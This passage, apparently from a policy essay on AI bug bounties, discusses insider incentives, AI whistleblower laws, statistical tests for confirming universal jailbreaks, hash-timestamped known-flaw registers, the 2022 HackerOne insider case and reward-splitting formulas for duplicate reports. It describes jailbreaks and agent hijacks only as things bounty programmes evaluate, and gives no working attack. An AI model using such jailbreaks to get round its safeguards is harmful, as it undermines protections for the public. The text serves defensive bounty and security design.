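A modest bonus makes sense for everyone else, like the accountant, and should go to the first employee who logs a flaw in enough detail for a colleague to reproduce it. It shouldn't cover flaws in employees' own work, or anything they found in assigned tests or read in other people's reports. The amount should be fixed in advance for clean cases. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates US derivatives markets, recently moved in this direction. From 16 October 2026 it presumes an award of 30% when it collects up to about $16.66 million, unless the whistleblower was culpable, delayed unreasonably or interfered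 with internal reporting. National Law Review's *CFTC Final Rule Establishes 30% Presumption for Some Whistleblower Awards* (2026) gives the agency's estimate that about 82% of successful awards could qualify.

Recognition without money costs little and gives insiders little reason to plant a flaw, but it is a weaker incentive than a share of a bounty. A developer could make recognition count towards promotion, but a promotion brings a raise, so insiders would again be tempted to manufacture findings.

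An outside channel is for reports that managers ignore. These could go to an independent reviewer who can order a fix and pay the employee from a budget the managers don't control. The SEC's 120-day wait would be too long, since anyone who found a universal jailbreak could use it for four months. Two weeks seems more suitable. The employee should also be able to claim only if the developer has neither fixed the flaw nor explained in writing why it won't. The SEC's rule has no such condition, and without one a friendly supervisor could ignore a report until the employee qualified, then take a share of the payment. Sending every internal report to at least two people would make this harder.

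The channel is of little use if an employee's contract forbids using it. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that in 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher at OpenAI, risked nearly $2 million in vested equity by refusing to sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. No plausible internal bonus would make up for a loss that large.

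### $2,000 inside or $15,000 through a friend

Suppose the developer in the invented scheme pays staff $2,000 for a top-grade finding outside their assigned work. An engineer with a universal jailbreak can take the $2,000, or give the method to a friend and split the $30,000 bounty evenly. Splitting the bounty earns her $13,000 more. The friend can also offer her more than half, because he earns nothing without her.

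The bonus is better at encouraging reports than at deterring cheating. An engineer who would never cheat, but might not bother to write up a flaw that isn't her responsibility, now gets $2,000 for an afternoon's work instead of nothing. The bonus does little to deter an engineer who is willing to cheat, because nearly all the deterrence comes from fear of dismissal. If losing her job would cost her $150,000, going through the friend is worthwhile with no bonus as long as her chance of being caught is below about 9%. With the bonus, that threshold falls only to about 8%.

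Raising the bonus to $15,000 would match an insider's share of an evenly split bounty, but it would be expensive. If staff log 40 top-grade flaws a year and leak another two to friends, the developer currently pays $80,000 in bonuses and $60,000 in bounties. With the higher bonus and no leaks, it would pay $630,000 for the same 42 flaws. That is $490,000 more, or $245,000 for each leak prevented, which would be justified only if a leak did a lot of damage.

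A high bonus would also encourage cheating inside the company. If one engineer plants a flaw, a colleague reports it, and they split a $2,000 bonus evenly, each gets $1,000, which is a poor return for risking their jobs. A $15,000 bonus would give them $7,500 each.

So the developer should keep the bonus small and accept the gap. It must also keep employees from collecting twice. Under Microsoft's FAQ rule on known but unfixed flaws, the engineer could log the jailbreak for $2,000, tip off her friend the same day and make $17,000. The developer should therefore pay nothing for an outside report of a flaw already in its internal log.

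### AI whistleblower laws in 2026

A developer's own channel is weakest when senior managers are hiding the flaw, and an employee may then need help from the law. No AI-specific law in force in the United States in 2026 appears to provide payments to whistleblowers.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act protects certain employees who report critical risks from retaliation and requires an anonymous reporting process. Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence* lists civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation and possible attorneys' fees, but no award for whistleblowers. Winshell's *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (2025) reports that late amendments narrowed whom the Act protects. New York and Illinois have also enacted frontier AI laws, and the American Enterprise Institute's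 *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three states' laws as dealing with transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act was still pending on 5 November 2026, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). It would protect current and former employees and contractors from retaliation. Anthropic's draft federal bill would also protect whistleblowers, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026).

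The Senate has passed one AI-related bill that does include payment, the Stop Stealing our Chips Act. It would give informants 10% to 30% of the fines collected for illegal exports of advanced chips, but it would not cover flaws in AI models. It would also exclude federal employees acting within the scope of their duties, another case of not paying people twice for the same work. The bill still needed the approval of the House and the president when *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate* appeared.

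An employee whose company hides a jailbreak might qualify for an SEC award if the company also misled investors about it, but the odds are poor. In 2025 the SEC awarded more than $60 million to 48 people and turned down 275 claimants, according to Legal 500's *SEC Whistleblower Awards Are Rebounding And Why Now Is The Time* (2026).

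## Checking that a finding is real, new and independently made

Exclusion rules and staff bonuses rely on people telling the truth about what they knew and when. A payer can test some of this by examining the report. The payer needs to know whether the attack works, whether anyone had found it before, and whether the finder worked it out without inside help. Each question is harder to settle than the one before, so checking them in that order and dropping reports that fail saves effort.

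### Reproducing the attack

In an independent reproduction, someone other than the finder runs the attack from the written instructions, on a fresh account, and gets the same result. One successful run is often enough for ordinary software, but not for an AI model, which can answer the same prompt differently each time. *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* reports that when an attack fails, Google's reviewers can't tell whether they made a mistake, the report is wrong, or the attack works only about once in a hundred tries. Closely related models also respond differently, and a problem can disappear and return as training changes. So a finder should record the exact model, date, settings and full conversation, and the developer should keep old versions of its models and filters for testing.

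Reviewers can't give every report this much attention. The share of genuine reports at curl, an open-source project that ended its bounty in January 2026, fell from above 15% to below 5% in 2025, according to Computer Weekly's *Vulnerability reports* (2026). At 5%, a reviewer reads twenty reports for each real flaw. In October, Markovic (2026) reported in *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty* that Google had stopped taking reports of product vulnerabilities in its open-source programme because invalid AI-generated submissions had overwhelmed its reviewers.

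GitHub, which hosts software projects, now requires a working proof of concept with every report, according to Help Net Security's *AI is drowning software maintainers in junk security reports* (2026). For an attack on a model, the equivalent would be a script that runs the attack and a log of all the finder's attempts, including the failures. The triager could then start by running the script.

A triager who is friendly with the finder could still approve a worthless report. GitLab tells its engineers to "trust but verify" the platform's validation and to use a dedicated test space when reproducing a flaw. For a $30,000 award, a second person should always repeat the whole test.

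### How many trials are enough

OpenAI requires a hijack of an agent to work at least 50% of the time, but its announcement doesn't say over how many attempts. The number of attempts matters a lot. Suppose a judge sets a pass mark of 40% to tell an attack that works 50% of the time from one that works 30%.

| Trials | Successes needed | Chance that a 50% attack passes | Chance that a 30% attack passes |
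|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 83% | 35% |
| 20 | 8 | 87% | 23% |
| 50 | 20 | 94% | 8% |
| 100 | 40 | 98% | 2% |

With ten trials, more than a third of the weaker attacks would pass. Fifty trials seems a reasonable standard for a top-grade award. If the judge requires 21 successes out of 50 instead of 20, about 90% of the stronger attacks would pass, but only 5% of the weaker ones would.

A pass mark below half makes an attack that works half the time less likely to fail by chance. If the judge required 25 successes out of 50, such an attack would fail 44% of the time. The drawback of the lower mark is that an attack with a true success rate of 40% passes slightly more often than it fails.

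A judge who wants to exclude those attacks too needs many more trials. To hold both kinds of error to 5%, the number is roughly:

$$n \approx \left(\frac{1.645\left(\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}+\sqrt{p_2(1-p_2)}\right)}{p_1-p_2}\right)^2$$

Here $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two success rates, and 1.645 is the number of standard deviations that cuts off the top 5% of a normal curve. Telling 50% from 30% takes about 62 trials. Telling 50% from 40% takes about 265, because halving the gap roughly quadruples the number needed. That many trials may still take little effort if a script can run and score them.

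The judge should fix the number of trials in advance, start each one in a fresh session and count them all, so that nobody can run several batches and keep only the best. If the early trials all fail, the judge should go back to the finder. An attack that works half the time would fail ten times in a row less than once in a thousand tests, so after ten straight failures, the judge's settings probably differ from the finder's or the attack is much weaker than she thinks.

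### Testing a universal jailbreak

A universal jailbreak has to work across many questions, so the judge also needs to choose which questions to ask. A fixed list like Anthropic's makes reports easy to compare, but a finder can tailor a technique to those questions.

A technique could pass OpenAI's test of five biological questions by luck. One that gets answers to half of all such questions has about a 3% chance of succeeding on any particular five. But a finder who tries twenty different techniques like this has a 47% chance that at least one will pass. She might then sincerely believe that she had found a universal jailbreak.

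The developer can guard against this by withholding some questions of the same kind and difficulty and testing each claimed jailbreak on them. A jailbreak that does much worse on these questions deserves a smaller reward. OpenAI can similarly pay less for findings that fall short of a universal jailbreak, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Doubles Bounty Reward To $50,000 In Safety Push*. Two people who don't know the finder's name should grade the answers separately, because a rubric like Anthropic's, which rewards detail and accuracy, leaves room for favouritism.

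### A register that neither side can backdate

Developers often reject a report by saying they already knew about the flaw, and the finder usually has to take their word for it. A known-issue register, a dated record of the flaws the developer knows about, would let her check that claim if she could be sure that nobody had added the entry after reading her report.

The developer can publish a cryptographic hash of an entry without revealing the entry, and later prove what it contained. A hash is a short string that a computer calculates from a file. SHA-256, a common method, produces 64 characters whatever the file's length. Changing one comma in the file produces a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same hash.

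The procedure has four steps:

1. When staff learn of a flaw, they write an entry with a working example and add a long random number. Without the random number, an outsider could guess the wording of a short entry and check the guess against the hash.
2. They send the hash to a timestamping service that the developer doesn't control, which publishes it with the date.
3. If a finder later reports the same flaw, the developer shows the original entry and the random number to her or, if the entry is too sensitive, to an outside reviewer.
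4. That person recalculates the hash and compares it with the published one. The entry counts only if its published date is earlier than the report.

Finders can use the same method. Someone who timestamps the hash of her draft before submitting it can prove that she had the jailbreak before any triager read about it. A security firm starting a contract could timestamp its list of unreported flaws instead of handing the list over, and reveal the relevant entry only if a dispute arises.

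A hash proves that a text existed by a certain date, but not that the text was any good. A developer could use a model to write thousands of vague entries, then open whichever one resembled a new report. To prevent this, an entry should count only if its example, unchanged, reproduces the reported flaw. An outside reviewer should also open a random sample of entries each year. Since every hash is public, finders would notice a sudden jump in the number of entries. The register still can't help with flaws that staff never log.

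Immunefi has introduced a tool that can warn a finder of a duplicate before she submits (Ng, 2026, *AI is driving a flood of crypto bug reports*). This saves everyone time, but a dishonest finder could test guesses on it to learn what other people have reported. A platform can reduce this risk by limiting how many drafts each person may check and keeping a record of those drafts.

### When are two jailbreaks the same?

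The dates on two reports show who found a flaw first only if both reports describe the same flaw. Engineers can usually trace a software bug to a faulty line of code. Jailbreaks can't be traced to a line of code, so it may be unclear whether a new wording exploits an old weakness or a different one.

Google gave three reasons in 2024 for leaving jailbreaks out of its bounty. It couldn't find good rules for duplicates that fitted its policy of paying only the first reporter. Jailbreaks also tend to affect only the user's own session, which makes their impact hard to assess, and a model may have an infinite number of them. Google planned to give selected researchers grants to study jailbreaks, partly to learn how to identify duplicates.

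SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* reports that the dedicated AI programme Google launched a year later, in October 2025, still excluded jailbreaks, prompt injections and alignment issues, though it covered attacks that change a victim's data or account. Google said that a reward programme was the wrong format for problems with content and asked people to use the reporting buttons in its products. Google's *Expanding Transparency* (2026), which announces new rules on publishing reports, doesn't bring jailbreaks into scope.

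Google's point about impact is weaker for OpenAI's and Anthropic's programmes, because a jailbreak that extracts instructions for a biological weapon endangers people far outside the user's session. Duplicates are still a problem. Anthropic pays only for a "novel" jailbreak, but its programme page doesn't define "novel".

One workable definition counts two jailbreaks as the same if a fix for the first also stops the second. If a finder files three versions of one jailbreak from three accounts, the developer could build a fix using only the first, then run the other two against it, with fifty trials each. If their success rate drops from 60% to almost nothing, the finder has probably found one flaw.

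The developer could abuse this test. A fix that makes the model refuse nearly every biology question would make all later jailbreaks count as duplicates, while one that blocks a single phrase would make every rewording count as new. So the reviewer should also run some harmless questions and a few unrelated jailbreaks against the fixed model. If the unrelated jailbreaks stop working too, the fix is too broad for the judge to use in comparing the two reports.

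### How HackerOne caught an employee copying reports

A finding can be real, and new to the developer's records, but still come from somebody else's work. One example of copying comes from HackerOne in 2022. TechTarget's *HackerOne incident raises concerns for insider threats* reports that an employee who started on 4 April had the job of triaging reports for many customers. The employee copied reports that outside finders had filed and sent them to the same customers under the name "rzlr", hoping for a second bounty.

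One target appears to have been Sage, a software company, which told The Stack (2022) that someone using the name rzlr had contacted it on 9 May. Sage said it could consider a bounty only for a report made through HackerOne. When the report arrived there, Sage found that another researcher had already reported the flaw, and on 20 May it told rzlr that it would not pay.

The investigation began a month later, on 22 June, when a customer contacted HackerOne about an anonymous message that was very similar to an earlier report. The message used intimidating language and was sent outside the platform. Finders often discover the same flaw independently, but this customer doubted that the similarity was a coincidence and gave detailed reasons.

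Dark Reading's *HackerOne Employee Fired for Stealing and Selling Bug Reports for Personal Gain* (2022) describes how HackerOne first looked for other explanations, such as an intruder or a misconfiguration that had exposed the reports. HackerOne then checked its access logs against the reports that customers thought rzlr had copied and found that "only a single employee had accessed each disclosure", according to the incident report quoted by Vice. It had a suspect within 11 hours of the customer's detailed complaint and moved to cut off the employee's access within 24 hours, on 23 June.

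Payments provided separate evidence against the employee, who had set up a second HackerOne account and collected bounties for a handful of reports. Security Affairs' *Unfaithful HackerOne employee steals bug reports to claim additional bounties* (2022) quotes HackerOne as saying that payment providers helped it trace the money to an account that benefited the employee. Network traffic also linked the second HackerOne account to the employee's main one. HackerOne notified seven customers on 29 June and fired the employee the next day. It treated all the copied reports as duplicates and said it had found none that had changed the reward for an original report.

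The access logs worked very well once someone had a reason to look at them. But HackerOne lacked an effective automatic alert, so the investigation began only after a customer complained, eleven weeks after the employee had joined. HackerOne then promised to add staff to watch for insider threats and to do more work on models that detect unusual access, according to Slashdot's *How Bug Bounty Platform HackerOne Handled Its Own 'Internal Threat' Actor* (2022). Sage's duplicate check stopped one payment but didn't reveal where rzlr had got the flaw. If someone had checked in May who had opened the earlier report, HackerOne might have caught the employee a month sooner.

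Tighter access rules would probably not have helped, since HackerOne's technical chief, Alex Rice, said the access was central to the employee's daily work. The usual background, criminal-record and reference checks had not helped either. HackerOne has since made second accounts harder to open. Ng reports that in the third quarter of 2026 it began requiring finders to verify their identities before submitting reports. An employee could still have a friend submit reports under the friend's own name.

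### Tracing a finding to its source

Whenever a duplicate arrived, a useful alert would list the staff who had opened the first report before the second came in, and flag anyone whose name kept recurring. A flag could still be a coincidence, depending on how many reports that person normally opens. Suppose seven reports look copied and a triager normally opens one report in ten. The chance that he would have opened all seven in the normal course of work is one in ten million. But if he handles half of all reports from the customers involved, the chance is one in 128, and a platform with dozens of such triagers could easily have one who fits the pattern by accident, so HackerOne was right to look for the money as well.

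Access logs are of little use against a planted flaw, because the person who planted it didn't need to read a report to know about it. The developer should instead check who introduced the flaw, who reviewed that change, and how soon afterwards the flaw was reported.

For a jailbreak, the developer can find the change that introduced the weakness by running the attack on old versions of the filter. With 64 saved versions, it can test the middle one, discard the half that can't contain the change, and repeat. This takes six rounds, or 300 trials at fifty per round. The method can mislead if the weakness came and went during training, so the developer should also test a few versions on either side of the suspected change.

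If the engineer who loosened the filter shares a flat with the finder, the developer has a strong lead. Without such a tie, the filter's change history is weak evidence, because the engineer who wrote most of the filter will also have made most of its honest mistakes. Even a report filed two days after a change can be honest, since finders can now scan each new release with AI tools.

The finder's working notes can help explain a quick discovery. Real searches usually leave failed attempts, half-finished ideas and wrong guesses about why something worked. Someone who received a finished jailbreak has none of these, but can now ask a model to invent them. Notes the finder timestamped during the search are therefore much stronger evidence than notes produced on request.

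A reviewer can also question the person who submitted the finding. Daniel Stenberg, who leads curl, told Computer Weekly that some people who submitted bug reports clearly didn't understand his follow-up questions and pasted in an AI system's replies. Such replies are a good reason to doubt a report's quality but a weak reason to suspect theft, because an honest finder may also rely on a tool he doesn't fully understand. Asking the submitter to adapt the jailbreak to a new question while the reviewer watches would be more informative, though even this may not expose someone whom an insider has coached well.

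Test-account logs are the best evidence of an honest search, because they record it as it happens. Anthropic requires finders to open their accounts with an email alias from HackerOne, so it should be able to match a report to the attempts that led to it. A log might show sixty failures, then a partial answer, then a jailbreak that works on most of the listed questions. A finder whose first attempt was a perfect jailbreak would need to explain how they came up with it.

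A finder's log may lack the early work for a good reason. She may have developed the method on a different company's model, or a colleague on her team may have done that work. If the developer wants a complete record, it should say in advance that top-grade claims must come from work done on the test account. It must then protect the logs from its own staff by requiring a second person's approval to open a finder's log before she has filed, and by recording each time staff do so.

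Publishing paid reports adds another check, because the original finder may be the only person who would recognise a copy of her work. From 1 December 2026, Google will automatically publish newly submitted reports that earn $10,000 or more, at least 30 days after the fix. Finders can remain anonymous and propose edits. An AI developer can't safely publish a working biological jailbreak, but it could let an outside reviewer compare each paid report with earlier reports that triagers rejected.

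### Copying or coincidence?

Suppose a reviewer has two reports of the same jailbreak. The second arrived three weeks after the first, so staff had time to leak the first report, and both contain the same odd error, such as a wrong name for a setting. This suggests copying, but the reviewer still needs to estimate how likely it is.

The answer depends on how common copying is to begin with. Assume that 2% of such late duplicates are copied, and that a shared odd error appears in 60% of copies but only 1% of independent reports. Out of 1,000 late duplicates, 20 are copies, and 12 of these share an error with the original. Of the 980 independent reports, about 10 do. The chance that a report with a shared error is a copy is therefore:

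$$\frac{0.02 \times 0.60}{0.02 \times 0.60 + 0.98 \times 0.01} = \frac{0.0120}{0.0218} \approx 55\%$$

This is ample reason to investigate and a poor reason to punish, because nearly half the people with a shared error would be innocent.

The percentages are invented, and a payer would have to estimate its own from past cases. AI tools are probably making a shared error weaker evidence of copying. HackerOne's chief executive, Kara Sprague, said in Help Net Security's *What human hackers still do better than AI, according to HackerOne's CEO* (2026) that adding more models doesn't necessarily bring the variety that different people do, especially when the models learned from similar data. Two honest finders who use the same model could easily repeat the same mistake. If 5% of independent reports shared an odd error instead of 1%, the chance of copying would fall from 55% to about 20%.

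Honest duplicates are also becoming more common. Google now receives 15 times as many duplicate reports as in 2023. If honest duplicates in the example rose fifteenfold while the number of copies stayed the same, a report with a shared error would have only about an 8% chance of being copied. A payer that set its rules a few years ago should recalculate them.

More evidence can raise the probability again. If the payer thinks wrongly condemning an honest finder is nine times as bad as letting a copier go, it should act only when it is at least 90% sure the finder copied. Starting from 55%, it needs further evidence that is about seven times as common among copiers as among honest finders. A test-account log with no failed attempts might qualify. But the new evidence has to be independent of the old. A second shared error adds little if both errors could have come from the same AI tool.

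### The finder's right to reply and appeal

A finder can often supply the missing evidence, so the payer should ask her before it decides. It should state the specific suspicion, such as "Your report contains the same wrong setting name as an earlier one," rather than just "We have identified a violation of our terms." She can then produce her notes or show that the error came from a public guide.

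On 28 June 2022, a Twitter account named rzlr accused HackerOne of banning its owner over "baseless claims with no details", according to The Stack. HackerOne had interviewed the suspended employee on 24 June and had strong evidence, so the complaint may have had little merit. But an honest finder banned without an explanation would make the same complaint, and outsiders couldn't tell the two apart.

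The payer can withhold the earlier finder's name, the full text of her report and the details of its own monitoring, as long as it explains the substance of the concern. If even that explanation would expose a dangerous jailbreak, an outside reviewer can examine the material and question the finder. When the suspect is a member of staff, the payer should secure the logs and suspend his access before raising the concern with him, as HackerOne did, because an early warning would give him time to destroy evidence.

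Ten working days seems a fair time for a reply. The payer can hold the reward meanwhile but should start fixing the flaw at once. If it still refuses to pay, it should give its reasons in writing and let the finder appeal once to someone who took no part in the first decision.

The appeal process should depend on the reason for the refusal. If the attack failed to reproduce, a new reviewer should repeat the agreed number of trials with the finder's exact settings, and the finder should be able to watch. If the developer says it already knew of the flaw, it should open the register entry and let the finder or the outside reviewer check the hash. If the developer suspects copying or a planted flaw, the new reviewer should see all the evidence, including anything that favours the finder.

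Appeals take time, and people who send careless AI-generated reports could send careless appeals too. The payer can limit this by requiring a working proof of concept before it accepts an appeal. It should also track how many refusals are overturned on appeal. If a third of its refusals for copying are overturned once finders can respond, its reviewers are mistaking coincidence for copying.

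## Dividing a reward when several people report the same flaw

Suppose a developer receives two reports of the same universal jailbreak, a week apart, and finds no sign of copying. It still has to decide who gets the $30,000 bounty. Any rule that pays the second finder would also pay a second account controlled by the first finder, or a friend he has told, because in each case the developer sees two names and two working reports.

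### Four ways to divide $30,000

The usual rule, which pays only the first person to report a flaw, is the safest against repeated reports, because filing the same flaw again through a second account or a friend earns nothing. But a finder who spends two days testing and writing up her jailbreak can lose the whole reward to someone who files a rough sketch after an hour. People therefore rush their reports, and the developer's staff have to finish the work. The developer could let a finder reserve her place by filing a working example, then give her a week to complete the report. It shouldn't accept a description alone, or people would reserve places for guesses.

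Paying only the first reporter also gives the developer a reason to claim that somebody else came first. Under the bounty terms in Immunefi's *Frankendancer* (2024), the team behind Firedancer, software for running the Solana blockchain, can't reject a report as a duplicate without specific proof that it already had the earlier one. If it has no proof, the report counts as valid.

Paying everyone in full would be generous to honest finders but very expensive. A finder and nine friends who all reported the same jailbreak could collect $300,000, or 30% of the yearly pool in the hypothetical scheme.

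An equal split caps the cost at $30,000, but a finder can still gain by reporting the same flaw more than once. Two finders who each report once get $15,000 each. If one of them files again from another account, he gets $20,000 and the other finder gets $10,000. With nine accounts he would get $27,000. He risks nothing by doing this, because his accounts still collect the whole $30,000 if nobody else has found the flaw. An equal split also delays payment to honest finders, since the developer can't work out the shares until it stops accepting reports of the flaw.

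Contest platforms split the reward among the people who report a flaw and also reduce the total with each duplicate. The table applies two versions of their formula to the $30,000 reward, along with a simpler rule that halves each person's share with each additional report.

| Rule | Each of two honest finders gets | If one files twice, he gets | The other finder then gets | Developer then pays |
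|---|---|---|---|---|
| First reporter takes all | $30,000 or nothing | No change | No change | $30,000 |
| Full pay for everyone | $30,000 | $60,000 | $30,000 | $90,000 |
| Equal split | $15,000 | $20,000 | $10,000 | $30,000 |
| Contest formula, d = 0.9 | $13,500 | $16,200 | $8,100 | $24,300 |
| Contest formula, d = 0.85 | $12,750 | $14,450 | $7,225 | $21,675 |
| Share halves with each report | $15,000 | $15,000 | $7,500 | $22,500 |

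### The contest formula

Code4rena once let anonymous people register freely, so one person could easily enter a contest under several names. Drastic Watermelon (2025), in *The Sybilooor's Guide to Audit Competition Math*, explains that the platform introduced its formula to discourage this. Each report of a flaw earns:

$$\text{points per report} = s \times \frac{d^{\,n-1}}{n}$$

Here $s$ is the severity (10 for a high-severity flaw, 3 for a medium one), $n$ is the number of reports of that flaw, and $d$ is a decay factor below 1. Dividing by $n$ shares the points equally, and the factor $d^{n-1}$ reduces the total as duplicates arrive.

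With $d = 0.9$, two honest finders of a high-severity flaw get 4.5 points each. If one of them files twice, the three reports are worth 2.7 points each, and he collects 5.4. Code4rena's *Awarding* gives the current value of $d$ as 0.85. At that value, two honest finders get 4.25 points each. If one of them files twice, he gets about 4.82, or 13% more, and the other finder's points fall by 43% to 2.41.

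The formula does work when nobody else has found the flaw. One report then earns 10 points, and two earn only 8.5 between them.

The gain can be larger when there are more honest finders. With two honest finders and $d = 0.9$, a cheat who files three times instead of once raises their points from 2.7 to 3.94. With $d = 0.85$, their points rise from 2.41 to 3.13. Lowering the factor therefore reduced the gain but didn't eliminate it.

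Two other platforms publish rules that don't match their own examples. Cantina's printed formula divides the full points by $1 + 0.8(n-1)$, but its examples of 4.5 and 2.7 points fit the older formula with $d = 0.9$. The difference matters because, under the printed formula, two reports of a flaw that nobody else found would earn 11.1 points in total, while a single report would earn 10.

HackenProof's *[CA] Bounty Distribution Rules* use $d = 0.9$ and say that filing from several accounts doesn't earn more money. If the formula gives the weight of each report, a second account can earn more. But HackenProof's worked example divides by the number of finders a second time. With that change, a second account gains nothing against one other finder, but against three others it would still earn about 15% more weight. A payer should publish a worked example in which somebody cheats, because a check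 like this takes only a few minutes.

### When a second account stops paying

Suppose $m$ other people have reported a flaw. A finder who files once gets $s\,d^m/(m+1)$ points. If he files twice, there are $m+2$ reports, and he gets $2s\,d^{m+1}/(m+2)$. The second account gains him nothing if:

$$\frac{2d^{\,m+1}}{m+2} \le \frac{d^{\,m}}{m+1}$$

Dividing both sides by $d^m$ and rearranging gives:

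$$d \le \frac{m+2}{2(m+1)}$$

The limit is 1 when there are no other finders, so any decay is enough. It drops to 0.75 with one other finder, 0.67 with two and 0.625 with three, and approaches 0.5 as the number grows. Code4rena's 0.85 meets the condition only when there are no other finders ($m = 0$).

If a second account isn't profitable, a third or fourth won't be either, so a payer doesn't need a separate condition for them. Going from $k$ accounts to $k+1$ is profitable only if $d$ is greater than $1 - m/((k+1)(m+k))$, and this threshold rises with $k$.

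Halving the payment per report each time someone files another is a simpler way to remove the gain from filing twice. If one report would earn a finder $500, a second cuts the payment for each to $250, so his total stays at $500. A third would reduce it to $375. He could still file a second report out of spite, since it would halve a rival's reward without reducing his own total. A payer worried about this would need to cut the payment by slightly more than half with each added report.

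Honest finders lose a lot of money when others report the same flaw. With a $1,000 reward, two finders get $500 each, three get $250, four get $125 and five get about $62. The payer spends about $312 in total on a flaw that five people found independently.

If the reward depends only on the number of reports, each additional report must cut the payment per report by at least half to keep a finder from gaining by submitting a duplicate. When each of $n$ reports earns $g(n)$, a finder who adds a second report goes from $g(n)$ to $2g(n+1)$, so he gains unless $g(n+1)$ is at most half of $g(n)$. To treat honest duplicates more generously, a payer needs other information, such as who is behind each account.

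Code4rena's formula already pays little to people who find common flaws. In its sample results, a high-severity flaw reported by one person earns him about $4,799. Another high-severity flaw has 19 reports, and the ordinary full-credit reports earn $17 each. An honest finder can't know in advance which kind of flaw she has, so she may spend a week on one that earns her $17.

### What the shared pool and bonuses change

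In a contest, a point is a share of a fixed pool, although these calculations treat it as having a fixed value. Suppose a contest pays out $100,000, ignoring bonuses, and two honest finders report the same high-severity flaw. Together they earn 8.5 points, and the reports of all other flaws earn 91.5, so the total is 100 and each finder gets $4,250.

If one of them files twice, that flaw's points fall to 7.225 and the contest total falls to 98.725. The cheat gets $4,879 and the honest finder gets $2,439. The cheat's gain is about 15% instead of 13% because each point is worth more. The other contestants share an extra $1,182, so they have little reason to complain.

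A smaller contest makes this worse. If that were the only flaw reported, the cheat's share would rise from half the pool to two-thirds whatever the decay factor. The limit of 0.75 is therefore slightly too high for a shared pool, and even halving leaves the cheat a small gain. A payer could avoid this by fixing the value of a point in advance, but then it couldn't promise to spend the whole pool.

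Code4rena adds 30% to the points of the report it selects for publication in each group. If the judge would select the cheat's report anyway, a second account gains him almost nothing, raising his points from 5.53 to 5.54. If the honest finder wrote the better report, a second account still raises the cheat's points from 4.25 to 4.82. The bonus therefore mainly discourages people who write good reports from filing twice.

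Judges can also give partial credit to a report that misses a flaw's full severity. If the cheat's second report were a careless copy that got 25% credit, his two reports would earn 4.01 points, less than the 4.25 he would get by filing once. The copy would need about 43% credit for him to break even. But it still counts as a full report in the decay formula, so at 25% credit it reduces the honest finder's points from 4.25 to 3.21.

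Two larger bonuses each pay 10% of the pool for high- and medium-severity flaws. The "hunter" bonus goes to the person or team with the most findings that few others reported. A flaw with two reports adds 5 points to each finder's hunter score, one with three adds 3.3, and one with five or more adds nothing. The "gatherer" bonus goes to whoever has the most valid findings, and a copy filed under another name doesn't help the main account win it. In the example, each bonus is worth about $10,000, so a leading contestant would be foolish to risk one for an extra $629, but someone with a single good finding has no such reason to hold back.

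### Keeping the number of duplicates secret

A cheat in a contest normally has to guess whether anyone else has found the same flaw. With $d = 0.85$, a cheat who files a high-severity flaw twice loses 1.5 points if nobody else has found it and gains 0.57 points if one other person has. If those are the only possibilities, filing twice raises his expected score only when the chance that someone else has found the flaw is above about 73%.

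Judging during the contest can remove this uncertainty. If a judge labels a report a duplicate while people can still file, the finder learns that reporting again from a second account would pay. Drastic Watermelon gives the example of someone who learns that a flaw has three reports, including his own. With $d = 0.9$, filing two more would raise his total from 2.7 to 3.94 points, without the risk that he is the only finder.

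Judges can still start work early if they keep duplicate labels and counts private until submissions close. However, honest finders then wait longer for feedback and may keep writing up flaws that many others have already reported. If a judge has to disclose this information about a flaw sooner, the contest should stop accepting reports of it.

Early fixes can leak information too. Cantina scores reports equally whenever they arrive, but encourages people to file early so the project can start on fixes. Another contestant who sees a fix will know that someone has reported the flaw. Code4rena makes projects promise not to fix or leak anything before the contest ends, except for urgent "live criticals". For those, only reports that meet special conditions can earn a share, which gives finders a reason to report promptly. This exception seems sensible because users shouldn't have to wait until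 the contest ends for a project to fix a critical flaw.

### More reports and more honest duplicates

A steep decay does more harm as more honest people find the same flaws, which happened much more often in 2026. Lee, HackerOne's vice president of operations, reports in *Navigating the AI Wave* (2026) that the company received 130% more reports in the third quarter than a year earlier, and 22% more than in the second quarter. He dates the change to February, when more capable AI models came out. Open-source programmes saw more duplicates because different people ran AI scanners on the same code.

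Report volume also grew quickly on other platforms. HackenProof received about 6,100 reports a month in the third quarter, 2.4 times its total for the previous December, according to Ng. Immunefi's volume rose 136% in the first nine months of the year. Wordfence's *The Increasing Role of AI in Vulnerability Research* (2026) gives more direct evidence of AI use. The company, which runs a bounty for WordPress software, began asking finders about their use of AI in late November 2025. The share of reports made with some help from AI rose from 16% in the first full week to about 66% by spring.

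AI probably caused much of the growth, but the platforms can't isolate its effect. Intigriti acknowledges that submission data alone can't prove the cause, and suggests that a beginner whose reports are valid about 15% of the time may now file five in the time he once needed for two. Invalid reports would then increase even if nobody became more careless.

Many of the extra reports are good, however. Willison (2026) quotes Willy Tarreau, who handles security reports for the Linux kernel, as saying that the kernel's security list went from two or three reports a week about two years earlier to between five and ten a day in 2026. Most were correct. Every day, different people using similar tools were also reporting the same bug as each other, which Tarreau said had never happened before.

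BTC-ECHO's *Solana von KI-Meldungen überrollt* reports that 162 people filed 809 reports in a Firedancer contest with a shared pool in April and May, which yielded 127 distinct findings. Almost half of the valid reports were duplicates. A rule that treats every duplicate as a possible second account would have penalised many honest finders there, so payers have more reason to try other defences.

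### Checking identities

HackerOne now requires an identity check, the most direct defence against one person using several accounts, because each person can verify only one profile, according to *ID Verification*. The finder photographs a physical identity document and may have to take a selfie. Verification lasts 12 months, and anyone who gets another person to complete it for them faces a permanent ban.

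Bugcrowd introduced a similar requirement in May for the bounty programmes it manages, after seeing people use several accounts to get round bans and spread out their submissions. It also limits how many unresolved reports an account with a poor record can have at once, which would have little effect if people could keep opening new accounts.

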